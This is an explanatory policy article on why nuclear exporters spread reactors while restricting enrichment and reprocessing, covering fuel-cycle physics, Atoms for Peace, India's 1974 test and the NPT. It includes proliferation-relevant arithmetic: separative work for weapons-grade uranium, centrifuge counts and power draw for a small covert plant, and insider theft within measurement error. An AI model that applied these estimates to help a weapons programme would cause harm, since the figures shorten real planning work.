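# Promoting nuclear power while restricting uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing

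## What are enrichment and reprocessing, and why single them out?

Since the 1950s, governments that export nuclear technology have encouraged other countries to build power reactors and buy the fuel for them, while trying to keep most of those countries from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. Enrichment, a step in making reactor fuel, raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Reprocessing, a step in recycling the fuel, chemically separates plutonium and leftover uranium from used fuel. Diplomats call these the sensitive steps because both have a place in a civilian power programme but can also yield the material for a nuclear bomb.

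Governments pursue this policy through treaties, export rules, bilateral agreements, fuel contracts and considerable diplomatic pressure rather than a single law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, checks that civilian material stays in civilian use. People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence are interested in the policy as a precedent because they want to know whether a dangerous part of that technology could be held back while the rest spreads. How good a precedent it is depends partly on physics, specifically on how cleanly the dangerous steps can be separated from the useful ones.

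### From the mine to the used fuel

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. The two are chemically identical and differ in weight by little more than 1 percent, so separating them takes special machines and many repetitions.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, lists the stages of the fuel cycle. Miners extract uranium ore, and a mill concentrates it into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant separates this gas into two streams: the product, a small stream richer in uranium-235, and the tails, a much larger stream that has lost most of its uranium-235. A fabrication plant makes the product into solid fuel, which spends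 about three years in a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*.

Used reactor fuel is intensely radioactive and still mostly uranium. The operator stores it. Some countries plan to dispose of it as waste, which the industry calls an open fuel cycle. Others reprocess it and make the recovered plutonium and uranium into new fuel, which closes the cycle. The IAEA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes reprocessing plants as large industrial facilities.

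Bomb material can come out of the nuclear fuel cycle at two points, the enrichment plant and the reprocessing plant. Natural uranium and ordinary reactor fuel are far too dilute for a weapon. Used fuel holds plenty of plutonium, but it is mixed with waste so radioactive that nobody can work on it without heavy shielding. A country can therefore have mines, a fuel factory and a dozen reactors, but without an enrichment or reprocessing plant it has no quick way to make a bomb. Reprocessing is the step to watch in a country that chooses the Canadian-designed Candu reactor, which runs on natural uranium and so doesn't need enrichment.

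### How much enrichment a bomb takes

Power reactors mostly use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at or above 20 percent as highly enriched uranium (HEU). It classes HEU as "direct use" material, which means that a bomb-maker would not have to enrich it further.

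The glossary also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these are planning figures that allow for processing losses and determine how often inspectors have to visit. Many writers mistake them for the minimum needed for one weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore points out that the agency is chronically short of money, which makes any change political. Dividing a stockpile by the significant quantity therefore gives only a rough count of possible bombs, and for plutonium that count may well be too low.

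The effort of enrichment has a unit of its own, the separative work unit (SWU), and enrichment companies sell their services by it. The formula is:

SWU = P × V(x_p) + T × V(x_t) − F × V(x_f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. V is the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value function measures how completely the two isotopes in a batch are separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the batch approaches pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. Separative work is the total value of the material leaving the plant minus the value of the material that entered. Because the process conserves uranium-235, the amounts of feed (F) and tails (T) for a given amount of product (P) follow from their uranium-235 concentrations (x): F = P × (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t), and T = F − P. The calculation is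 the same for any type of enrichment machine.

A 1-gigawatt reactor, a normal large unit, might need 20 tonnes of fuel a year, enriched to 4.5 percent uranium-235. If the enrichment plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaves tails at 0.25 percent, each kilogram of fuel requires 9.22 kg of natural uranium and leaves 8.22 kg of tails. The value function is 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so each kilogram of fuel takes 2.78 + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) = 6.87 SWU. Twenty tonnes take about 137,000 SWU, close to the World Nuclear Association's round figure of 140,000 for a typical reactor of this size.

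The same plant could instead make uranium for weapons. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes 195 kg of natural uranium and 208 SWU. One significant quantity at that level weighs 27.8 kg, because it must contain 25 kg of uranium-235, so it takes about 5,800 SWU. At 137,000 SWU a year, a plant just large enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make the material for about 24 bombs a year. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, uses somewhat different assumptions about the weapon and the tails and gets 15 to 30.

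A country with enough enrichment capacity to make its own fuel for even one large reactor also has enough to enrich uranium for a nuclear arsenal. Much of the policy follows from this.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it can fuel a reactor. The table tracks one significant quantity from natural uranium to that level, with tails at 0.25 percent throughout.

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of all the work |
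|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | about 140 | 5,410 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21 | 587 kg | 4,030 SWU | 70% |
| 20% (start of HEU) | 4 | 126 kg | 5,250 SWU | 91% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 42 kg | 5,650 SWU | 98% |
| 90% (weapons) | 0.1 | 28 kg | 5,780 SWU | 100% |

The second and third columns show why. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and most of it is removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 of these heavier atoms for each atom of uranium-235. By 4.5 percent enrichment, the plant has removed almost 120 of them, leaving 21. The batch has also shrunk from more than five tonnes to less than 600 kg, so each further step handles far less material. Going from 4.5 to 90 percent therefore takes less than a third of the total work, though the percentages suggest much more. Holdren finds much the same with 93 percent as the target: 71 percent of the work is done at 5 percent enrichment,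 and 97 percent at 60 percent, the level Iran had reached before the American strikes of June 2025.

A stockpile of ordinary reactor fuel therefore considerably shortens the time needed to make material for a weapon. The plant in the example would need about two weeks at full capacity to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium, but less than five days if it started from fuel at 4.5 percent. These theoretical figures exclude the time operators would first need to rearrange the plant. Turning the finished material into a weapon would take longer still, and Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for Iran to do so.

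Uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent used to be rare, but that is starting to change. Several designs for small reactors call for high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which is still legally LEU. Most people in the field define HALEU as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, though the World Nuclear Association starts the range at 5. In September 2026 the American enrichment company Centrus agreed to supply HALEU to the reactor developer Antares, with deliveries to begin by the end of the decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026).

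Specialists disagree about whether high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is a weapons material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) reported that five scientists had concluded that HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment. The American Nuclear Society raised concerns about the scientists' article in an open letter to the journal. Holdren thinks a bomb becomes theoretically possible at about 20 percent but is hardly practical, because it would need so much uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) noted that in January 2025 the head of the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons complex, said it was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. Whatever such a study concludes, a plant that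 makes fuel at just under 20 percent has only about a tenth of the work left to reach weapons grade, compared with more than a quarter for a plant that stops at 5 percent.

### Plutonium, made in every reactor

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor inevitably makes it, because some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, more than half of this plutonium then splits inside the reactor, supplying about a third of the heat in an ordinary reactor. The rest makes up about 1.15 percent of the used fuel. The 20 tonnes of fuel in the worked example would therefore contain about 230 kg of plutonium. The association, which assumes 25 tonnes a year, gives a figure of up to 290 kg. At 8 kg for each significant quantity, 230 kg is enough for nearly thirty bombs a year, so the two routes give a country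 with one reactor about the same potential to make bombs.

Uranium-235 is hard to obtain because it is so dilute. Chemists can separate plutonium from the uranium around it in used fuel because the two are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that they need a plant where machines do the work behind thick shielding.

A country needs longer to make bomb parts from material that it still has to enrich or reprocess. The IAEA estimates the "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb, at one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, one to three weeks for plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated, and seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form. For LEU the estimate is three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the country has already built and tested every plant it needs, so a country without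 a reprocessing plant would need more time to use the plutonium in its used fuel.

Reprocessing began as a weapons technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) recounts that American scientists developed it during the Second World War and that some of the plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb. Civilian interest came later, because of fears that the world would run short of cheap uranium. Today reprocessing countries mix recovered plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, but they have separated much more plutonium than they have used. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association, with the largest stores in Britain and France. That is more than 47,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", and none of it is still protected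 by the radiation of used fuel.

### Can plutonium from power reactors go into a bomb?

Plutonium from power-reactor fuel can be used in weapons, though it is less suitable the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Over time, heavy isotopes build up in the plutonium, above all plutonium-240, which make a weapon harder to design and the material more unpleasant to handle. Specialists call plutonium weapons-grade if it has no more than about 7 percent plutonium-240, and reactor-grade if it has 19 percent or more. If reactor-grade plutonium were useless in weapons, reprocessing power-reactor fuel would be fairly harmless and the case for restricting it would be much weaker.

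The US government, which has more experience of weapons design than any civilian body, considers reactor-grade plutonium "weapons-usable, whether by unsophisticated proliferators or by advanced nuclear weapon states" (Department of Energy, *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, 1997). The department grants that it is less convenient than weapons-grade plutonium, which every state with plutonium weapons had until then chosen to make for them. In the 1980s the United States even considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. But the department attributes the disadvantage to extra complexity in design and handling, and much less to how well the finished weapon would work.

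The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, replies that its plutonium-240 content makes reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb". It adds that no one has ever produced weapons material from the reactor types that make up 96 percent of the world's capacity. But on the same page it accepts that there is "no uncertainty that such material can be made to explode", though it says there is no known case of anyone having done so.

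That point depends on an American nuclear test in 1962. In 1977 the United States announced that the device had contained reactor-grade plutonium. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper from Australia's safeguards office written in the late 1990s, explains why the announcement is less conclusive than it seems. In 1962 the Americans had only two grades, and anything with more than 7 percent plutonium-240 counted as reactor-grade. In the 1970s they introduced an intermediate "fuel-grade" and raised the reactor-grade threshold to 19 percent. The United States had not disclosed the composition of the test material when the paper was written, and the paper reports suggestions that it would now count as fuel-grade. Other analysts maintain that it was reactor-grade by the modern definition too.

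Both sides accept that reactor-grade plutonium can explode and that a weapons programme would choose something purer if it could. They disagree about whether a government or group that couldn't get purer material would use it. On this question the Energy Department is the more credible source, because it knows what weapons designers can do and had no fuel to sell. The 1962 test adds little support to either side. In practice, the IAEA has taken the cautious view and classes all plutonium as direct-use material, except for a rare kind that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238.

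Reactor operators can partly choose the plutonium's purity, because fuel removed from a reactor early contains plutonium better suited to weapons. In the early 1970s, according to the Australian paper, leaking fuel rods led the operator of the Dresden-2 power reactor in the United States to unload its whole first core early, with a few hundred kilograms of plutonium at or near weapons-grade. Such fuel is uncommon. In October 1996, about 97 percent of the plutonium in used light-water reactor fuel under IAEA inspection came from fuel that had stayed in the reactor long enough for its plutonium to count as reactor-grade. Even so, the isotopic mix is a weak barrier to weapons use, much weaker than the lack of a reprocessing plant.

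### What outsiders can see and count

A power reactor is hard to hide because it is large, it needs a great deal of cooling, and a foreign supplier has usually built it. Centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that do all of the world's commercial enrichment today, are easier to hide. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours tight controls, treats enrichment as a special risk partly because a government can put centrifuges in a small building or underground, and Iran and North Korea have shown how hard such sites are to find.

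A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one significant quantity a year can be small. A modern commercial centrifuge of the kind Holdren describes is about 4 metres tall and 20 centimetres across and delivers some 50 SWU a year, so about 120 of them would supply the 5,800 SWU required. With the cruder centrifuges Iran had before the 2025 strikes, the number would be between about 600 and 7,000, depending on the type, which would still fit in a hall or two. The plant's electricity use would not attract attention either. The World Nuclear Association puts modern centrifuges at about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU and Holdren at 100 to 150, so the plant would draw a steady 30 to 100 kilowatts or so.

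The policy took shape when commercial enrichment meant gaseous diffusion, which consumes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU). A diffusion plant sized to supply one large reactor would draw about 39 megawatts continuously. Centrifuges can do the same work with one or two megawatts. They came into commercial use in the 1960s and weakened the policy by making enrichment plants smaller, cheaper to run and harder to detect.

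Full-size centrifuge plants remain quite visible. In *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, Zhang (2026) used satellite images to date the start of work on a new plant at Lanzhou to around October 2024 and its apparent completion to February 2026. Inspectors worry more about a small, undeclared second plant, perhaps with machines and staff from the existing one. They have a wider right to look for such sites only in countries that have accepted an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol.

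Holdren calls reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and more difficult to conceal than enrichment, and this is true of most used fuel. The Australian paper makes an exception for fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor and then cooled for years. Such fuel is much less radioactive, and a secret plant to reprocess it could be small and extremely difficult to detect.

Even when they are declared, enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to inspect than reactors. Reactor fuel comes in sealed, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so the IAEA calls a reactor an item facility. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are bulk facilities, where the material moves through pipes and tanks as gas, liquid or powder, and inspectors have to measure it. In a large plant, even a small percentage error is a large amount of material. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium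 a year and measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone inside the plant could try to steal plutonium slowly enough to stay within that uncertainty.

Few organisations sell the enrichment services that other countries are supposed to buy. According to the World Nuclear Association, four producers held almost all of the world's enrichment capacity of 61.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year in 2022: Russia's Rosatom, with 44 percent of the total, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano.

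Iran follows the arrangement at its only power reactor, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast, but has also built its own enrichment plants. Russia supplied the reactor, delivers its fuel and takes back the used fuel, so Bushehr does not need Iranian enrichment. Holdren cites estimates that, before June 2025, the plants could deliver 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was less than the roughly 150,000 SWU a year Bushehr would need, but enough for between ten and seventeen significant quantities a year.

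## Why did governments decide to spread reactors in the first place?

The first American plan for controlling nuclear energy would have barred every country, including the United States, from owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant. After the plan failed in 1946, the United States tried secrecy, but the Soviet Union and Britain built bombs anyway. By 1953 President Eisenhower expected the knowledge to spread whatever he did, so he offered other countries help with reactors. His government hoped to win friends in the Cold War, open markets for American firms and gain some influence over how recipients used the technology.

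### A plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity and development agency. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious solution, which was for governments to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check that they kept their word.

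Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. They doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought that an agency which only inspected would soon know less than the operators it was watching. They worried even more about rivalry, because a government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

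They proposed instead an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous activity. Only the authority could lawfully have a uranium mine or a plutonium plant, so inspectors who found any other could raise the alarm without having to establish what it was for. The authority would also do research and build reactors, which would attract good scientists and keep its knowledge up to date.

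The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and making the weapon. The dangerous activities were uranium mining, enrichment, running reactors that make plutonium, reprocessing and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could freely use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and could run small research reactors. The consultants were less sure about large power reactors, but were willing to leave them under national control, with light supervision, if they ran on "denatured" fuel and did not make more bomb material.

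Denaturing meant mixing the uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, so that it would still work as fuel but would be hard to use in a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Newspaper readers took this to be a technical solution. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (State Department, 1946) includes a press release from that April in which twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected this impression. They said that denaturing could not by itself make the material safe. If a country already had a plant to remove the added isotope, the delay might be only some months.

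The later policy restricts only the activities closest to making a bomb. Countries now own uranium mines and reactors of every kind, and diplomats single out only enrichment and reprocessing. Under the 1946 proposal, the authority would probably have owned ordinary power reactors because they make plutonium. The consultants knew their proposal had drawbacks. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, they expected the authority to generate about one more in the dangerous reactors that supplied the fuel. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

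### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority but added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The United States would wait until the control system was working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of its existing ones. In the meantime, it would release its technical knowledge in stages.

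Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban, with the veto intact. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union did soften its public line on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, shows that he agreed in November to propose permanent inspection bodies. But these would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

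The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

Baruch's insistence on punishment gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but a gentler proposal would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either.

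### Secrecy fails

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave the government a monopoly on bomb material and largely stopped American officials from sharing nuclear information with other countries, even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime project.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had already advised against relying on secrecy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain followed in October 1952. Eisenhower later told his advisers that the American attitude to the British had been "foolish and stupid" and that the United States had lost a great deal because of it.

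In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) started from the premise that secrecy had failed. He told the delegates that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier, and that the knowledge several countries now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". If so, refusing to help them would gain the United States little time and no goodwill.

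Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would hold and guard it like a bank. The agency would lend out experts and allocate the material for electricity, medicine and farming, especially in countries short of power. Each contribution would also leave a little less for weapons. Eisenhower said a great advantage of the plan was that governments could start at once, without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to agree on worldwide inspection. The consultants of 1946 had wanted international ownership because they thought inspection alone was too weak, but Eisenhower's plan could begin without either.

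### What the United States hoped to gain

The minutes of a National Security Council (1955) meeting fourteen months after the speech show how strongly foreign policy drove the programme. Admiral Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the military chiefs objected to a plan for foreign scientists to help build an experimental power reactor in the United States. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that it would be disastrous to abandon Atoms for Peace after promising so much, and dreaded what would follow if the Soviets got ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, said the speech had transformed attitudes at the UN to the United States. He wanted the programme to draw young leaders from around the world to the American side.

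The economic case was much weaker, and those at the meeting knew it. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson kept bringing up the cost of nuclear power. Robert Cutler, who had briefed the meeting, called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap nuclear electricity to countries that lacked the skills to use it. Eisenhower answered with some impatience that coal cost $62 a ton in Paris and that reactors might pay in the Andes even if they did not pay at home. He wanted to move quickly with Turkey, a strong ally that was short of electricity.

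American companies also stood to gain. In August 1955 the government announced the first price list for selling and leasing enriched uranium and heavy water abroad, according to *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report from that month. By early 1957 about a dozen American firms were offering research reactors for export.

Officials also hoped for oversight. A progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957) lists the programme's official aims, which included American leadership, cohesion among friendly countries, continued access to foreign uranium and preventing the diversion of material to weapons. The agencies acknowledged a large gap in the aim on diversion, which covered only the bomb material that the United States supplied. The new material that recipients would make with American equipment was an equally important problem, "if not more important". This gap would grow as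 the programme spread more power reactors.

### What the United States shared

Congress replaced the 1946 law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors and let the government share civilian technology with countries that signed an agreement. These are now called 123 agreements, after the section of the Act that requires them. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated 43 of them, most for research reactors. The government had also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. In early 1955 Strauss reported that about 300 foreign students were coming for training and that interested countries were receiving enough books on nuclear power to fill about 60 metres of shelves.

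At first the United States limited almost all the uranium it exported to 20 percent uranium-235. It later relaxed the limit and supplied research reactors with HEU fuel, some of it enriched to more than 90 percent. A country that took enough of this fresh fuel for a bomb would need neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant.

The largest release of knowledge came at a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955. The IAEA counts 1,428 participants and 1,067 papers from 38 governments. The United Nations' *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956) includes a 771-page volume on reactor technology and chemical processing, which made the chemistry of reprocessing public. Publishing it seemed less reckless then, because engineers feared a uranium shortage and wanted plutonium for fuel. The United States also learned about foreign nuclear work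 at the conference. In a letter written within a week of it, the Atomic Energy Commission (1955) said its staff had brought back a large amount of information that would be useful to the intelligence agencies.

At least one government analyst saw the danger almost immediately. Farley (1955), in *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy*, a State Department memo from that October, summarises a draft by Harold Knapp of the AEC. Knapp thought the main threat from Atoms for Peace was the spread of knowledge about reactors and plutonium separation, rather than the uranium the United States might supply. He wrote that any reasonably industrialised country could now learn from published work how to build, for around half a million dollars, a plant that separated about 20 kg of plutonium a year. A natural-uranium reactor to go with it would cost $10–15 million. By the IAEA's present measure, 20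 kg is two and a half significant quantities. Knapp named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina as countries that might take this route.

The reactor was therefore by far the more expensive part, and reactors were what the programme was offering to help countries acquire.

### The agency Eisenhower proposed

Governments approved the IAEA's statute unanimously in October 1956, and the agency began work the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. The agency never became much of a bank for nuclear material. The United States promised it 5,000 kg of enriched uranium, but the Soviet Union did not accept the idea of shrinking the arms race by pooling weapons material, and most countries preferred to deal directly with a supplier.

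The agency's lasting importance came from inspection, which Eisenhower had set aside to get the plan started. Its statute gave it the power to apply safeguards, and American bilateral agreements contained similar rules. But as of early 1957, no American inspector had visited any site under those agreements. The State Department and AEC report also noted that India seemed determined to avoid safeguards altogether.

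### How India got its plutonium

India's reactor predated the inspection system. Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to provide a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, and in 1956 the United States agreed to supply about 19 tonnes of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. According to CNDP (2022), an Indian group that campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, the "CIR" in the reactor's name, CIRUS, stood for Canada India Reactor, and "US" was added for the American heavy water.

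CIRUS started up in 1960. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports an estimate in American documents that India could produce up to 12 kg of plutonium a year. India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had insisted on regular inspections.

India needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. It began building one on the same site in 1961 and first reprocessed CIRUS fuel there in 1964. American and Indian documents described the plant as India's own work, which is plausible because the chemistry had been published. *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, a later account of what a US Senate committee learned, says instead that a secret group of American and European companies supplied the plant. Foreign firms may well have provided designs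 or equipment, which would make India a poorer example of what a country can do from published papers alone. Either way, India had a reprocessing plant that no supplier could inspect or close.

American and Canadian officials had several years' warning that India might explode a nuclear device. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) collects many of their documents. In late 1970 the State Department told India that a "peaceful" nuclear explosion could not be distinguished from a weapons test, and that exploding a device would violate the agreements on American nuclear assistance. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning about Canadian plutonium. Indian officials maintained that they were free to use plutonium from their reactors for peaceful explosions, and in 1972 State Department analysts predicted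 that India would use this argument to justify a test. The idea seemed less strange then than it does today, because the United States and the Soviet Union were themselves studying nuclear explosives for digging and mining. But President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger cared little about the spread of nuclear weapons, and neither made India's plans a priority.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. American officials first suggested that the American heavy water in CIRUS had leaked away and been replaced before the reactor made the plutonium. According to the account of the Senate's findings, more than 90 percent of that water was still there after ten years.

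The attempt to separate useful technology from dangerous technology had failed at reprocessing. Under the 1946 proposal, an international authority would have owned both CIRUS and the reprocessing plant beside it. Under the policy that developed later, India could have had the reactor, but suppliers would have tried to stop the reprocessing plant, and inspectors would have tracked the used fuel. In the 1950s the suppliers did not try to stop the plant or have the fuel tracked. They kept enrichment secret, but CIRUS used natural uranium, which does not need enrichment. Otherwise they relied on a promise of peaceful use that did not define "peaceful".

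Cutting off help after the test had limited effect. Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union stepped in as a supplier. It had privately tried to discourage the test but did not criticise it afterwards. The exporting countries' more lasting response was to agree on common export controls.

### Did the programme do more harm than good?

Critics of Atoms for Peace argue that it helped states acquire nuclear weapons, and India is their best evidence. The programme and its Canadian counterpart supplied the expensive part of what India needed to produce plutonium and trained people to run it, while the Geneva conference published the chemistry of reprocessing, the remaining step. Knapp described this danger in 1955, so the critics are not relying on hindsight.

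Defenders reply that the knowledge was spreading anyway and that the United States got something valuable for its help. The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* calls the speech the president's most important nuclear initiative. In 1957 the State Department and the AEC thought the programme's greatest achievement might be the awareness that peaceful nuclear work needed international control, along with the first steps towards a control system. They were judging their own work when the system had hardly inspected anything, but later events give their view considerable support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on the IAEA to check its members, which would have been much harder to arrange if governments had first had to create an inspectorate.

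The defenders are more convincing on the decision to share reactors at all. Secrecy had already failed against two countries, and the Soviet Union and others would have sold reactors if the United States had not. Their case is much weaker on how the suppliers shared the technology. The suppliers obtained no inspections in return for publishing the reprocessing chemistry or for supplying CIRUS on a promise. Researchers have since used statistics to test whether nuclear aid in general made countries more likely to seek bombs, which cannot be determined from one case.

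This help gave the United States real but uneven influence. A country whose reactors needed American enriched uranium had to stay on reasonably good terms with Washington or find another supplier. As early as 1957, officials noticed that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, disliked this dependence and seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material.

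## Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty give countries a right to enrich?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing, and its members have argued about the omission for much of that time. The most convincing reading is that a member may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes as long as inspectors can check what it does, but no other country has to sell it the technology.

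### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), as published by the UN's disarmament office, has eleven articles and divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

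Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". That last phrase rules out the argument India made for its 1974 test, that the device was for peaceful uses such as excavation. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty.

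Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including material in plants it built itself. Members also may not export nuclear material, or special equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

In return, Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Members also promise each other the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

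Article X lets a member leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea is the only country to have announced that it was leaving, and Iran was still considering doing so in October 2026, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). Article X does not require a country that leaves to give up what it built as a member. A government could therefore build an enrichment plant lawfully, under inspection, and keep it after leaving, when inspectors would no longer have rights under the treaty.

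### What inspectors can and cannot check

A non-nuclear-weapon state meets Article III by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declaring its nuclear material. Plant operators keep accounts of the material. Inspectors audit the accounts, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved between visits. At the end of each period they work out how much is missing:

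material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero at a reactor, but it almost never is at an enrichment or reprocessing plant, partly because some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors there have to judge whether the gap is bigger than ordinary errors would explain.

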